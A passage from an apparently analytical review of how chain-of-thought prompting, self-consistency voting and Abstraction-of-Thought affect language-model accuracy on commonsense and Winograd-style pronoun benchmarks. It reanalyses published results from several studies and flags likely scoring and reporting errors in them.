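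The scores don't show where the improvement came from. Sprague and colleagues report accuracy on individual questions, not on pairs of twin questions, and WinoGrande's filter removed one twin from many pairs. A model might have gained by responding more reliably to the word that differs between twins, or by guessing better on questions whose twin is missing from the set.

### Does size predict the gain?

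The GPT-4o, Claude, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemini 1.5 families each have two models in the table, and in each pair the smaller or cheaper one gained more or lost less. In three of the five pairs, the difference is under a point. The pattern also depends on the measure of improvement, because a model that already gets most questions right has fewer errors to correct. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points and the 70B version 3.0, but those gains removed 9% of the smaller model's errors and 16% of the larger one's. The order also reverses for the Claude pair on this measure, but not for the Qwen pair.

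The open models, whose sizes are public, show no trend with size either. The six with 7 to 9 billion parameters gained 2.3 points on average, and the two with 70 and 72 billion gained 2.1. Llama 2 7B scored 50% with either prompt, which is chance, so it may have been too weak for the task. Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are the same size, both improved.

Chain length is a slightly better predictor of which models gain. The five models that wrote more than 600 characters before answering all gained at least 3 points. The three that wrote 200 or fewer, all from Google, lost 1.4 points on average. The longer chains may have helped more, or the Google models may have differed in some other way. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B wrote some of the longest chains and had the largest loss, so length alone doesn't explain much.

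### The other commonsense sets

The same calculation for the other sets shows how much an average over "commonsense" hides. Each row covers all 14 models without solved examples.

| Question set | Average difference | Readable replies only | Models that gained | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | +4.3 | +3.8 | 11 | −2.7 to +10.3 |
| WinoGrande | +2.3 | +2.0 | 10 | −2.8 to +7.3 |
| PIQA | +0.1 | 0.0 | 8 | −5.2 to +4.5 |
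| CommonsenseQA | −1.3 | −0.7 | 4 | −6.4 to +1.6 |
| Social IQa | −1.3 | −1.3 | 4 | −4.6 to +2.4 |

Of the datasets covered here, StrategyQA is the only one on which Sprague and colleagues found a consistent benefit, with statistically significant gains for 10 models. This isn't surprising, because its questions require several facts. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) found a similar contrast when comparing the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on made little difference to commonsense questions that need one fact, but clearly improved answers to questions that combine several.

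Chain-of-thought prompting still slightly lowers accuracy on CommonsenseQA, as it did for GPT-3 in 2022. It does not lower accuracy on WinoGrande, even though those questions also tend to depend on one piece of everyday knowledge. One possible reason is that WinoGrande offers only two candidates, and the sentence usually rules one of them out. In CommonsenseQA, a model can reason its way to any of several defensible options.

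Some of the most striking results for individual models come from unreadable replies:

- Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.4 points on CommonsenseQA, but the program couldn't read 8.6% of its replies with chains. Among readable replies, the loss was 0.8.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 5.2 points on PIQA, or 1.2 among readable replies.
- Gemma 2 9B gained 7.3 points on StrategyQA, but 11.7% of its direct answers were unreadable. Among the rest, it did 1.3 points worse with chains.

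Sprague and colleagues adjusted their prompts and programs to keep unreadable replies below about 15% for every model and dataset. That limit is low enough for arithmetic, where chain-of-thought prompting often adds 50 points, but on a commonsense dataset, that many unreadable replies can change whether the prompting appears to help or hurt.

### With and without solved examples

Sprague and colleagues repeated only two of these five sets, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, with solved examples, using 10 of the models. With these examples, Llama 2 7B scored slightly below chance on CommonsenseQA, so the following averages leave it out.

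| Set and prompt | Direct | With chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, no examples | 80.1 | 78.8 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, solved examples | 80.2 | 81.1 | +1.0 |
| StrategyQA, no examples | 70.2 | 74.5 | +4.3 |
| StrategyQA, solved examples | 74.7 | 77.7 | +3.1 |

On CommonsenseQA, the examples raised accuracy with chains by more than 2 points and did not change direct accuracy. This fits the idea that worked examples teach a model to settle on one option, although some of the improvement came from more readable replies. With the examples, chains scored 1 point higher than direct answers, but the difference is close to zero without Qwen 2 7B, which gave unreadable direct answers to 9.9% of the questions. Good examples therefore seem to prevent the loss from chains on CommonsenseQA without producing a gain.

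The wording of the instruction mattered less. The team tried four common step-by-step instructions on Llama 3.1 8B across seven question sets, and none was consistently better than the others.

### Newer models and the problem of the direct answer

*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) compares seven newer, mostly small models on 15 question sets. It reports that chains of thought produced large gains in mathematics but slight or negligible ones on Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and an easy set of science questions. One model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gained on almost every set, including some on which the others lost accuracy. This agrees with the earlier results for trained student models, in which training mattered more than size.

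In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models, though on mathematics, logic and encyclopedic questions rather than everyday knowledge. Even when told never to show any working, 29 open models gave long answers to a third of the mathematics questions. Many of these answers contained reasoning, so the "direct answer" baseline already included part of the effect that researchers wanted to measure.

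To prevent this, the team wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 tokens, or a few words. For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by 2.7 points over a requested direct answer and by 16.0 points over a forced one.

Sprague and colleagues' WinoGrande figures are largely free of this problem because the models began their direct answers almost immediately. The problem may still affect many of the published comparisons the team collected. Repeating their study with newer models would be harder because some leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

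Ariel and colleagues also give a reason to distrust rankings based on small gains. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from chains was only 0.7 points. Forcing answers instead of requesting them changed which model gained more in 21% of pairs. Most models also differ little on WinoGrande, so another prompt might well change their order.

### Asking the same question 25 times

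Sprague and colleagues based all their scores on one reply per question, so their results can't show how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* by asking each question 25 times under each condition.

The models answered the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice set in biology, physics and chemistry. The prompt included "Think step by step", an instruction to answer directly without explanation or thinking, or, in the default condition, neither.

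Step-by-step prompting raised the average accuracy of the five models that were not trained to reason before answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. GPT-4o Mini gained 4.4, which was not statistically significant. But the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 runs rose only for Sonnet, by 10.1 points. It did not change significantly for GPT-4o and fell for the other three models, including a drop of 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

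Average accuracy can rise while this stricter score falls. Suppose that, with direct prompting, a model always gets four questions out of ten right and always gets the other six wrong. Both scores are 40%. Now suppose that with chains it gets the four easy questions right 97% of the time and the six hard ones 30% of the time. Its average accuracy rises to 57%. But the chance of answering an easy question correctly 25 times in a row is

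$$0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$$

and for a hard question it is practically zero. The expected share of questions with a perfect record is therefore only 19%. Meincke and colleagues offer much the same explanation: chains help with difficult questions but introduce occasional errors on easy ones.

The 25-run score is group consistency applied to 25 copies of the same question. It is strict, since a model that is right 95% of the time has only a 28% chance of getting all 25 right. It suits uses in which one error in 25 is unacceptable, but the average is more informative for most other purposes.

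The results may not carry over to commonsense questions. Many GPQA questions involve calculation or a long argument, so a chain of thought can help more there than on a pronoun puzzle. But people find pronoun puzzles easy, and Meincke and colleagues saw new errors appear on easy questions. Their data can't show which effect would be larger. Sprague and colleagues' GPQA results don't help either, because all 14 of their models scored between 18% and 28% with both prompts, about the same as guessing among four options.

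Step-by-step requests to these five models also took 35% to 600% longer than direct requests, an extra 5 to 15 seconds. Three reasoning-trained models took 20% to 80% longer when the prompt asked for steps. Two of them gained about 3 points on average, and the third lost 3.3. Many of the models without reasoning training wrote out some reasoning by default, so asking for steps made less difference compared with the default than compared with forced short answers.

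### Voting among chains

When repeated runs produce different answers, the answers can be combined. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several chains. They prompted models with worked examples and sampled 40 chains per question. They expected correct chains to agree more often than faulty ones because reasoning can go wrong in many ways.

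One of their examples asks whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. When PaLM chose the most probable word at each step, it wrote that it was and answered yes. Two of the sampled chains compared the city with Albany, New York, and correctly answered no. One of these gave slightly wrong population figures for both cities, but the vote counts only the final answers.

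The table compares a single chain, written by taking the most probable words, with a vote among 40:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion | 51.4 → 55.7 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 57.9 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 79.0 → 80.7 | 75.3 → 81.6 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 46.6 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 61.7 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 73.4 → 79.8 |

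Voting raised every model's score on both sets, by 1.6 to 8.3 points. Sometimes it made up for the accuracy lost with a single chain. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with direct prompting, 79.1% with one chain and 86.3% with a vote. But UL2 scored 54.9% on StrategyQA after voting, below the 59.0% it had scored with direct prompting in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

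### When a vote makes things worse

Voting makes a model's most common answer more certain, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose each chain for a two-option question has probability $p$ of reaching the right answer. With an odd number $n$ of chains, the vote is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

A model that leans towards "the man" in the lifting schema might get the "weak" sentence right in 90% of its chains. The "heavy" sentence is harder for this model because the answer is the son. The table shows the effect of voting when the model gets the "heavy" sentence right in 60% of its chains and when it does so in only 40%.

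| Number of chains | "Weak" right | "Heavy" right, if p = 0.6 | Both right | "Heavy" right, if p = 0.4 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 54% | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% | 68% | 32% | 31% |
| 41 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Voting nearly eliminates the model's errors at 60%, but at 40% it reinforces the bias and lowers the chance of getting both twins right from 36% to 10%. With five chains, single accuracy stays at 65% because the improvement on "weak" offsets the loss on "heavy". An experimenter who measured only single accuracy would see no harm until the number of chains grew larger.

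When a question has more options, a vote can succeed with a smaller share of correct chains, provided that the wrong answers are spread out. If 40% of chains choose the right option on a CommonsenseQA question and 15% choose each of the other four, the vote will usually be right. A pronoun question with two options always needs more than half of its chains to be right, because all the wrong chains choose the same option.

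Voting can go wrong with more options too, if a biased model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares one sample with a vote among 64 for small models on GPQA Diamond, and reports that voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the questions. Agreement among the samples also failed as a warning sign. This casts doubt on using agreement as a measure of confidence, which Wang and colleagues had proposed after finding that answers to school arithmetic problems were more often right when more of the chains agreed.

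Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers to each question. On two multiple-choice sets of science and general knowledge, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched from about 0.6 to about 0.75. However, it also reduced the share of questions that the models mostly got wrong, by a factor of 2.7 on average across five sets, which left fewer questions where voting could do harm. On two-option questions, any two wrong answers already match, so reasoning could only reduce the share of questions mostly answered wrong.

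Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident reasoning chains, using eight models and five question sets, and none significantly outperformed a plain majority vote.

### Cost against gain

Sprague and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much text the models wrote for each additional correct answer. On WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution, the 14 models wrote an average of 450 characters before answering and gained 2.3 points, or about 20,000 characters (some 3,500 words) per additional correct answer. On the school word problems in GSM8K, chains averaged 680 characters and raised accuracy by 52 points, or about 1,300 characters per additional correct answer, roughly one-fifteenth as much. On CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, the models wrote hundreds of characters and on average did slightly worse.

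Voting takes more compute because the model has to generate several chains for each question. Using 40 chains instead of one raised PaLM's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains, since accuracy usually levels off quickly.

Neither study compared chains with direct prompting that used the same amount of computation. To make that comparison, Sprague and colleagues suggest combining direct answers to several differently worded prompts. Repeating one direct prompt wouldn't be enough, because a vote among many one-letter answers converges on the letter to which the model already assigned the highest probability. Different wordings could cancel out some of a model's biases, such as a bias toward the first name mentioned. On WinoGrande, where the average gain from a chain is about 2 points, a few extra direct answers might achieve as much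 with far less text.

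## Pronoun puzzles rewritten to mislead the model

WinoGrande tried to remove questions that a model could answer by word association. Han and colleagues instead wrote questions on which word association gives the wrong answer. If written steps lead a model to work through the situation in a sentence, they should help more on these questions than on WinoGrande, where they added only about 2 points.

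### Reversing a schema

In the Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge, the first sentence of the lifting schema becomes "The bodybuilder couldn't lift the frail senior because he was so weak." The second sentence replaces "weak" with "heavy". The reasoning is the same as for the man and his son, so "he" is the bodybuilder in the first sentence and the senior in the second. But "weak" is more closely associated with frail seniors, and "heavy" with bodybuilders, so word association favors the wrong answer in both sentences.

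The team wrote the first set of schemas by hand. They tried to replace the people or things in each of the 273 original questions with others that would suggest the wrong antecedent and make Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, answer incorrectly. They succeeded with 101 questions.

For the second set, researchers gave a language model examples of reversed schemas and asked it for similar ones. In one example, a bike passes a car because "it" is fast or slow, and the suggested replacements are a truck and a sports car. In another, a ring that doesn't fit into a handbag becomes a pebble that doesn't fit into a schoolbag. Researchers then checked that each new sentence made sense, that the reasoning hadn't changed and that word associations favored the wrong answer. This produced 410 questions.

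Some reversals are weaker than others. In one example given to the model, elite students bully undisciplined students, and the sentence ends with either "so we punished them" or "so we rescued them". Association misleads here because undisciplined students seem more likely to be the bullies. The suggested replacement has lawyers bullying homeless people, and a model could easily guess from association alone which group needed rescuing.

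Han and colleagues also tried to reverse WinoGrande questions, but gave up because some of the originals could already be answered by association, despite the filter.

### How far GPT-4 fell

A model that relied only on association would choose the senior for "weak" and the bodybuilder for "heavy". Both answers are wrong, so its single and pair accuracy would both be zero. A score below the guessing baseline (50% for single accuracy, 25% for pair accuracy) can therefore mean that association is misleading the model, if the scoring program read its answers correctly.

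Without a solved example, GPT-4's single accuracy fell from 85.92% on the original schemas to 53.92% on the hand-written reversals and 54.63% on the machine-written ones. With one solved example, it fell from 91.91% to 76.47% and 74.63%, respectively. The example thus cut the average drop from about 32 points to 16.

The two accuracies also show what kind of errors the model made. If single accuracy is $s$ and pair accuracy is $p$, then

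$$\text{one twin right} = 2(s-p), \qquad \text{neither right} = 1-2s+p$$

When both answers are readable, a model that gets exactly one twin right has named the same antecedent twice, and a model that gets neither right has swapped the two antecedents, as association predicts. The table applies these formulas to GPT-4.

| Schemas | Solved examples | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
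| Original | none | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Hand-written reversals | none | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| Machine-written reversals | none | 28% | 53% | 19% |
| Original | one | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Hand-written reversals | one | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| Machine-written reversals | one | 61% | 27% | 12% |

Association explains only part of the fall. On the machine-written schemas without an example, GPT-4 chose the same antecedent for both sentences in more than half the pairs. It got both sentences wrong in 19% of pairs, less often than if it had guessed each answer separately. The results with one example show the effect of association more clearly, because the share of pairs with both wrong rises from 2% on the original schemas to 12% or 16%.

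The layout of the question may account for some of the repeated answers. In the sample exchanges that Han and colleagues published, "What does 'he' refer to?" appears only once, below both sentences, so a model without an example to follow might give one name for both. But GPT-4 got 81% of the original pairs right without an example, so layout alone can't explain the difference.

There are other reasons not to attribute the whole fall to association. The original scores cover all the schemas, while the hand-written reversals cover only some, and the team chose replacements on which another language model had failed. The original sentences have also been on the web for years, and Han and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized them. If so, even neutral new wording would lower the scores. Testing neutral replacements in the same schemas would have separated the two effects. A human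 score on the reversed schemas would also have helped, since people might hesitate too when they read about a bodybuilder who is too weak to lift a frail senior.

### Six prompts on three models

Han and colleagues tested the effect of written steps on Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, but not on GPT-4. The newest of the three, Llama 3.1, dates from July 2024, and none is a reasoning-trained model.

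Two of the six prompts contain no solved example. One asks the model to compare the two sentences and answer the questions, and the other uses "Let's think step by step". The remaining four each contain one solved example. In the direct version, a fish ate a worm and "it" was hungry or tasty, and the prompt gives only the answers. Another adds two sentences of reasoning, including that whatever gets eaten is the tasty one. A third takes its example and explanation from WinoWhy, a dataset of reasons for Winograd answers. In that example, firemen arrived before or after the police because "they" were coming from so far away. The last prompt is Abstraction-of-Thought, the team's own method.

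Each cell in the next two tables gives single accuracy and then pair accuracy. The first table covers the hand-written schemas:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 60.73 / 47.05 | 31.37 / 11.76 | 30.39 / 7.84 |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 40.24 / 34.14 | 45.10 / 45.10 | 23.53 / 3.92 |
| One example, answers only | 62.74 / 47.05 | 64.71 / 52.94 | 50.00 / 13.73 |
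| One example with steps | 58.82 / 41.18 | 76.47 / 64.71 | 48.04 / 13.73 |
| WinoWhy example with steps | 51.96 / 33.33 | 77.45 / 68.62 | 25.49 / 5.88 |
| Abstraction-of-Thought | 70.58 / 54.90 | 78.43 / 68.62 | 52.94 / 19.61 |

The second covers the machine-written schemas:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 50.97 / 40.48 | 32.43 / 6.83 | 24.39 / 6.83 |
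| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 50.98 / 41.18 | 36.10 / 31.22 | 24.63 / 6.83 |
| One example, answers only | 63.41 / 49.75 | 59.27 / 47.32 | 44.63 / 16.10 |
| One example with steps | 60.24 / 43.90 | 71.95 / 56.09 | 43.17 / 14.63 |
| WinoWhy example with steps | 57.56 / 34.63 | 72.20 / 57.07 | 47.80 / 13.17 |
| Abstraction-of-Thought | 68.29 / 56.09 | 71.95 / 57.56 | 42.20 / 20.49 |

The published scores for "Let's think step by step" follow no clear pattern. On the hand-written schemas, the instruction cut GPT-3.5's single accuracy by 20 points, raised Llama's by 14 and lowered Mistral's by 7. On the machine-written schemas, it left GPT-3.5 and Mistral almost unchanged and raised Llama's score by 4 points.

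The GPT-3.5 results with the instruction may be in the wrong columns. Nearly all the other pair accuracies correspond to a whole number of pairs, out of 51 in the hand-written set and 205 in the machine-written set. But GPT-3.5's 34.14% on the hand-written set would be 17.4 pairs out of 51, while 34.14% of 205 is 70. Its 41.18% on the machine-written set isn't a whole number of pairs out of 205, but 41.18% of 51 is 21. If the two results were swapped, the instruction lowered GPT-3.5's single accuracy from 60.73% to 50.98% on the hand-written schemas and from 50.97% to 40.24% on the machine-written ones. A loss of about 10 points on each is more plausible than a loss of 20 on one and nothing on the other.

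### Did the program read the answers?

With no example in the prompt, Llama and Mistral scored about 31% and 30% on the hand-written schemas, well below chance. Associations may have misled the models, or the scoring program may have failed to find their answers.

The paper's appendix lists the prompts but not how the team extracted answers. Only the prompts with a solved example show the model how to format its two answers. The "Let's think step by step" prompt also lacks the second request, "Therefore, the answer is", that Kojima and colleagues used to get a readable answer after the chain of thought.

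The next table converts the hand-written results into counts of how many of the 51 pairs the model got fully right, half right or fully wrong. For GPT-3.5, the instruction row uses the corrected columns.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 24 / 14 / 13 | 6 / 20 / 25 | 4 / 23 / 24 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21 / 10 / 20 | 23 / 0 / 28 | 2 / 20 / 29 |
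| One example, answers only | 24 / 16 / 11 | 27 / 12 / 12 | 7 / 37 / 7 |
| One example with steps | 21 / 18 / 12 | 33 / 12 / 6 | 7 / 35 / 9 |
| Abstraction-of-Thought | 28 / 16 / 7 | 35 / 10 / 6 | 10 / 34 / 7 |

Oddly, with "Let's think step by step", Llama got both twins right in 23 pairs and both wrong in 28, but never just one. This could happen if Llama always chose different antecedents for the twins, but it would have had to reverse the answers in 28 pairs. With one example and steps, it got both wrong in only 6. Missing answers are a more likely explanation for many of the 28, since a reply that the program can't read counts as two errors. They probably don't explain all of them, because that would mean Llama made no mistakes in any readable reply.

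Mistral's results also suggest missing answers. Adding one solved example, without any steps, reduced the number of pairs in which it got neither twin right from 24 to 7. An example of how to write the answers probably wouldn't have helped so much if association had caused those failures. Even with the example, Mistral gave the same antecedent for both twins in 37 of 51 pairs, so the changed word usually didn't affect its answer.

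The prompt without an example is also a poor baseline for direct prompting. It doesn't forbid explanations, and asking a model to compare two sentences encourages them. Ariel and colleagues found that open models often wrote long answers even when told to show no working. The first two rows may therefore compare two kinds of chain of thought, one of which the scoring program parsed better.

### Adding steps to the same example

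Comparing the answers-only fish-and-worm prompt with the version that includes steps largely avoids the formatting problem. On the hand-written schemas, the steps raised Llama's single accuracy from 64.71% to 76.47%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 62.74% to 58.82% and Mistral's from 50.00% to 48.04%. On the machine-written schemas, Llama gained 12.7 points, while GPT-3.5 lost 3.2 and Mistral lost 1.5.

The hand-written set is too small to settle much. With 51 pairs, the standard error of a pair accuracy near one half is

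$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{51}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 points, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-3.5's loss in single accuracy amounts to four questions out of 102, and Mistral's to two. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-3.5's score with one example and no steps is 63.73% rather than 62.74%, a difference of one question, presumably because the team ran the test twice.

Llama's gain is more secure because it appears on both sets. On the machine-written set, the steps added 52 correct answers out of 410, a gain of 12.7 points. If the two prompts' results differed on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of that gain would be about 2.5 points. The true standard error is higher because several questions come from the same original schema, but the gain would exceed the margin of error even if the standard error were twice as large.

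With written steps, Llama reversed fewer schemas, which fits the idea that steps help against misleading associations. Pairs with both twins wrong fell from 12 to 6 on the hand-written set and from 59 to 25 on the machine-written set. Pairs with only one twin right, where Llama named the same antecedent both times, stayed at 12 on the first set and rose from 49 to 65 on the second. In Sprague and colleagues' tests on WinoGrande, the same size of Llama 3.1 gained only 3 points from chains. That comparison is loose, because their prompts had no solved examples and Han and colleagues didn't try chains on the original schemas.

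GPT-3.5 didn't benefit in this way. It got neither twin right in 11 hand-written and 47 machine-written pairs without steps, and in 12 and 48 with them. Each drop in accuracy with the fish-and-worm steps is small enough to be chance, but accuracy also fell on both sets with steps from WinoWhy, by 10.8 and 5.9 points, and with "Let's think step by step". Since all six comparisons go the same way, written steps probably did make this model slightly worse at these puzzles.

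The two fish-and-worm prompts also differ in the order of their examples. In the version with answers only, the "hungry" sentence comes first, so the answers are the fish, then the worm, which is the order in which the sentence mentions them. In the version with steps, the "tasty" sentence comes first, so the answers are the worm, then the fish. A model that copied the order of the answers might do better or worse as a result. This doesn't explain Llama's gain, because Llama did just as well with the WinoWhy example, whose answers follow the order of mention.

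Mistral's results with the WinoWhy example are harder to interpret. Its single accuracy was 24.5 points lower than with the direct example on the hand-written schemas, but 3.2 points higher on the machine-written ones. Both sets test the same kind of reasoning, so the difference is more likely due to unreadable answers than to the content of the steps.

### Five versions of the same problem

The machine-written set contains several versions of each original schema. Han and colleagues put them in groups of five to measure group consistency.

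| Prompt | Group consistency |
|---|---|
| No example | 15.68% |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 10.00% |
| One example, answers only | 17.64% |
| One example with steps | 19.61% |
| Abstraction-of-Thought | 27.45% |

The paper doesn't name the model. Every score is low, so the model often solved one version of a problem but failed another that required the same reasoning. Consistency appears to fall with the instruction and rise with steps in the example.

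These differences come from very few groups. Four of the five scores match 8, 9, 10 and 14 groups out of 51, and the fifth, 10.00%, fits 5 out of 50. If so, adding steps to the example gained one group, and "Let's think step by step" lost three. It is unclear where 51 groups would come from, because 205 pairs in groups of five make 41. Han and colleagues point out that a prompt with higher accuracy can produce lower consistency, which is true in principle, but a difference of one group is weak evidence for it.

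### Replacing the people before reasoning

Abstraction-of-Thought is a form of chain-of-thought prompting in which the model first removes the misleading details. For the first bodybuilder sentence, the intended steps are:

1. Replace the people with neutral labels: "PersonX couldn't lift PersonY because he was so weak."
2. Solve the simpler problem. PersonX failed to lift someone, so the weak one is PersonX.
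3. Translate the answer back. PersonX is the bodybuilder.

"PersonX" has no association with strength or weakness, so the only information left is who tried to lift whom.

The team used a slightly different prompt. Its solved example is about a "tasty fish" that ate a worm, and it replaces the animals with "predator" and "prey". These labels add useful information, since a predator is the one that eats and is therefore the hungry one. The example is also a misleading schema, because it calls the fish tasty while "it was tasty" refers to the worm. It therefore shows the model a misleading association and how to handle it correctly, which the ordinary example with steps doesn't. Some of the gain may come from that demonstration rather than from abstraction. A prompt with the tasty fish and ordinary steps would have tested this.

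Abstraction helped GPT-3.5 most. Compared with ordinary steps, it raised single accuracy by 11.8 points on the hand-written schemas and 8.0 on the machine-written ones, and pair accuracy by 13.7 and 12.2. Llama's single accuracy rose 2.0 points on the hand-written schemas and did not change on the machine-written ones, and Llama did about equally well with the WinoWhy example. Mistral's single accuracy rose 4.9 points on the hand-written schemas and fell 1.0 on the machine-written ones, though it got more pairs right on both. On the machine-written schemas, Llama and Mistral had higher single accuracy with the WinoWhy example than with abstraction, so Han and colleagues' claim that abstraction beat the other prompts on both measures and both sets holds for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama or Mistral.

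The wording of the prompt also mattered. The paper's appendix gives results for three versions of Abstraction-of-Thought, apparently all on GPT-3.5, and the main results come from the best one:

| Version | Hand-written, single / pair | Machine-written, single / pair |
|---|---|---|
| First, used in the main results | 70.58 / 54.90 | 68.29 / 56.09 |
| Second | 65.68 / 41.17 | 67.80 / 42.43 |
| Third | 61.76 / 43.14 | 65.36 / 41.46 |

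The other two versions did about as well as ordinary steps on pair accuracy, and worse than one example with no steps. Picking the best of three prompts and reporting its score on the same questions tends to exaggerate its advantage. The gain for GPT-3.5 may be real, but another team using its own wording shouldn't expect to match it.

In one published example where Abstraction-of-Thought succeeds, James asks "the rejected person" for a favour, and the sentence ends either "but he was refused" or "but he refused". With ordinary steps, the model said "he" was James both times, explaining that James was the subject of the sentence and so the one who refused. With Abstraction-of-Thought, it first wrote that James was making a request and the rejected person was receiving it, and then got both versions right. It never replaced either of them with a general label, so stating who was doing what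 to whom may have been enough.

The method failed on the bodybuilder example. The model replaced the bodybuilder with "a strong individual" and the frail senior with "a physically weaker individual", so the new sentence read: "The strong individual couldn't lift the weak individual because he was so weak." This abstraction kept the misleading trait and made it more prominent. The model then reasoned that the lifter should be strong and the other person weak, and answered "frail senior" for both twin sentences, which is correct only for the "heavy" version.

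A good abstraction for this task drops the people's traits and keeps their roles in the event, such as "lifter" and "person lifted", which would work in the same way as predator and prey. But a model has to know which details are misleading before it can remove them. If a program made the replacement instead, comparing the model's answers before and after would show how many errors the associations had caused. Han and colleagues left the replacement to the model, so their results combine the effect of removing the associations with the model's skill at removing them.

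### Rewriting sentences without reversing them

Other researchers have reworded pronoun problems without trying to make association misleading. Their results help show how much of the drop in performance on reversed schemas might come from new wording alone.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. Five language models generated paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best one for each question, correcting 433 by hand. They also dropped 82 questions with faults such as bad grammar or an answer that could be guessed by simple association. Three people checked a sample of 100 paraphrases. All three accepted 85, and at least two accepted 97.

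All ten main models did worse on the paraphrases. The table shows results for four of these models, along with results for 100 questions from the original Winograd set that the team paraphrased in the same way.

| Model | WinoGrande → paraphrase | Original Winograd → paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 → 58 | 86 → 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78 → 70 | 88 → 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 → 68 | 86 → 58 |
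| OPT 66B | 69 → 58 | 82 → 58 |

Across the ten models, accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points on WinoGrande and by 18 to 32 points on the original Winograd questions. Memorization could explain why accuracy fell more on the Winograd questions. One large collection of training text contains 58% of them, but only 22 (1.7%) of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions. Memorization doesn't explain much of the fall on WinoGrande, because the models trained on that collection did not do significantly better on the 22 questions they had seen. It could also have contributed to GPT-4's fall on reversed schemas.

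Part of the fall may also come from the change in scoring. Gevers and colleagues compared probabilities instead of asking the models for an answer. For the original sentences, they filled the blank with each candidate and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. They consider this a better measure of coreference resolution, but it sums the log probabilities of each candidate's tokens, which puts long or unusual names at a disadvantage whether or not they are correct.

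This method doesn't let the model write out steps, so the study can't show whether they would have helped with the paraphrases. Still, the drops of 6 to 12 points are several times the average gain of about 2 points from chains on WinoGrande. Even if half of the drop comes from the scoring, rewording a puzzle can matter more than switching from direct to step-by-step prompting.

In *EvoGrad*, Sun and Emami (2024) started with 14 sentences that every model they tested had answered correctly, and had people change them a word at a time. For example, a person changed the ending of "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until _ was full" to "because _ was empty", where the answer is still the cup. People wrote 182 variations, ChatGPT brought the total to 1,414, and automatic synonym replacement brought it to 3,691. On the validation questions from the largest set, GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% and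 people 92.8%.

GPT-3.5 received 30 solved examples without written steps, and the study did not test chain-of-thought prompts. The results show that a model that solves a sentence can still fail on close variations of it, even with many examples. Some of the gap may come from ambiguity in the questions. In one variation, Samantha welcomes Monica, who is being prosecuted, into a church because "_ was a law-abiding person". The expected answer is Samantha, but a reader who thinks Monica is innocent could reasonably choose Monica.

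Sun and Emami also propose a measure of stability called error depth, the average number of changed words in the sentences that a model gets wrong. If a model fails on sentences with 5, 6 and 5 changes, its error depth is 5.33. A higher figure is supposed to mean that the model withstands more changes. But the measure leaves out how many sentences the model got right at each number of changes, so a model that guessed at random would have an error depth close to the average number of changes in the whole set. RoBERTa was the most accurate of three fine-tuned models on WinoGrande, at 76%, and had the lowest error depth. Accuracy at each number of changes would be more useful for comparing prompts.

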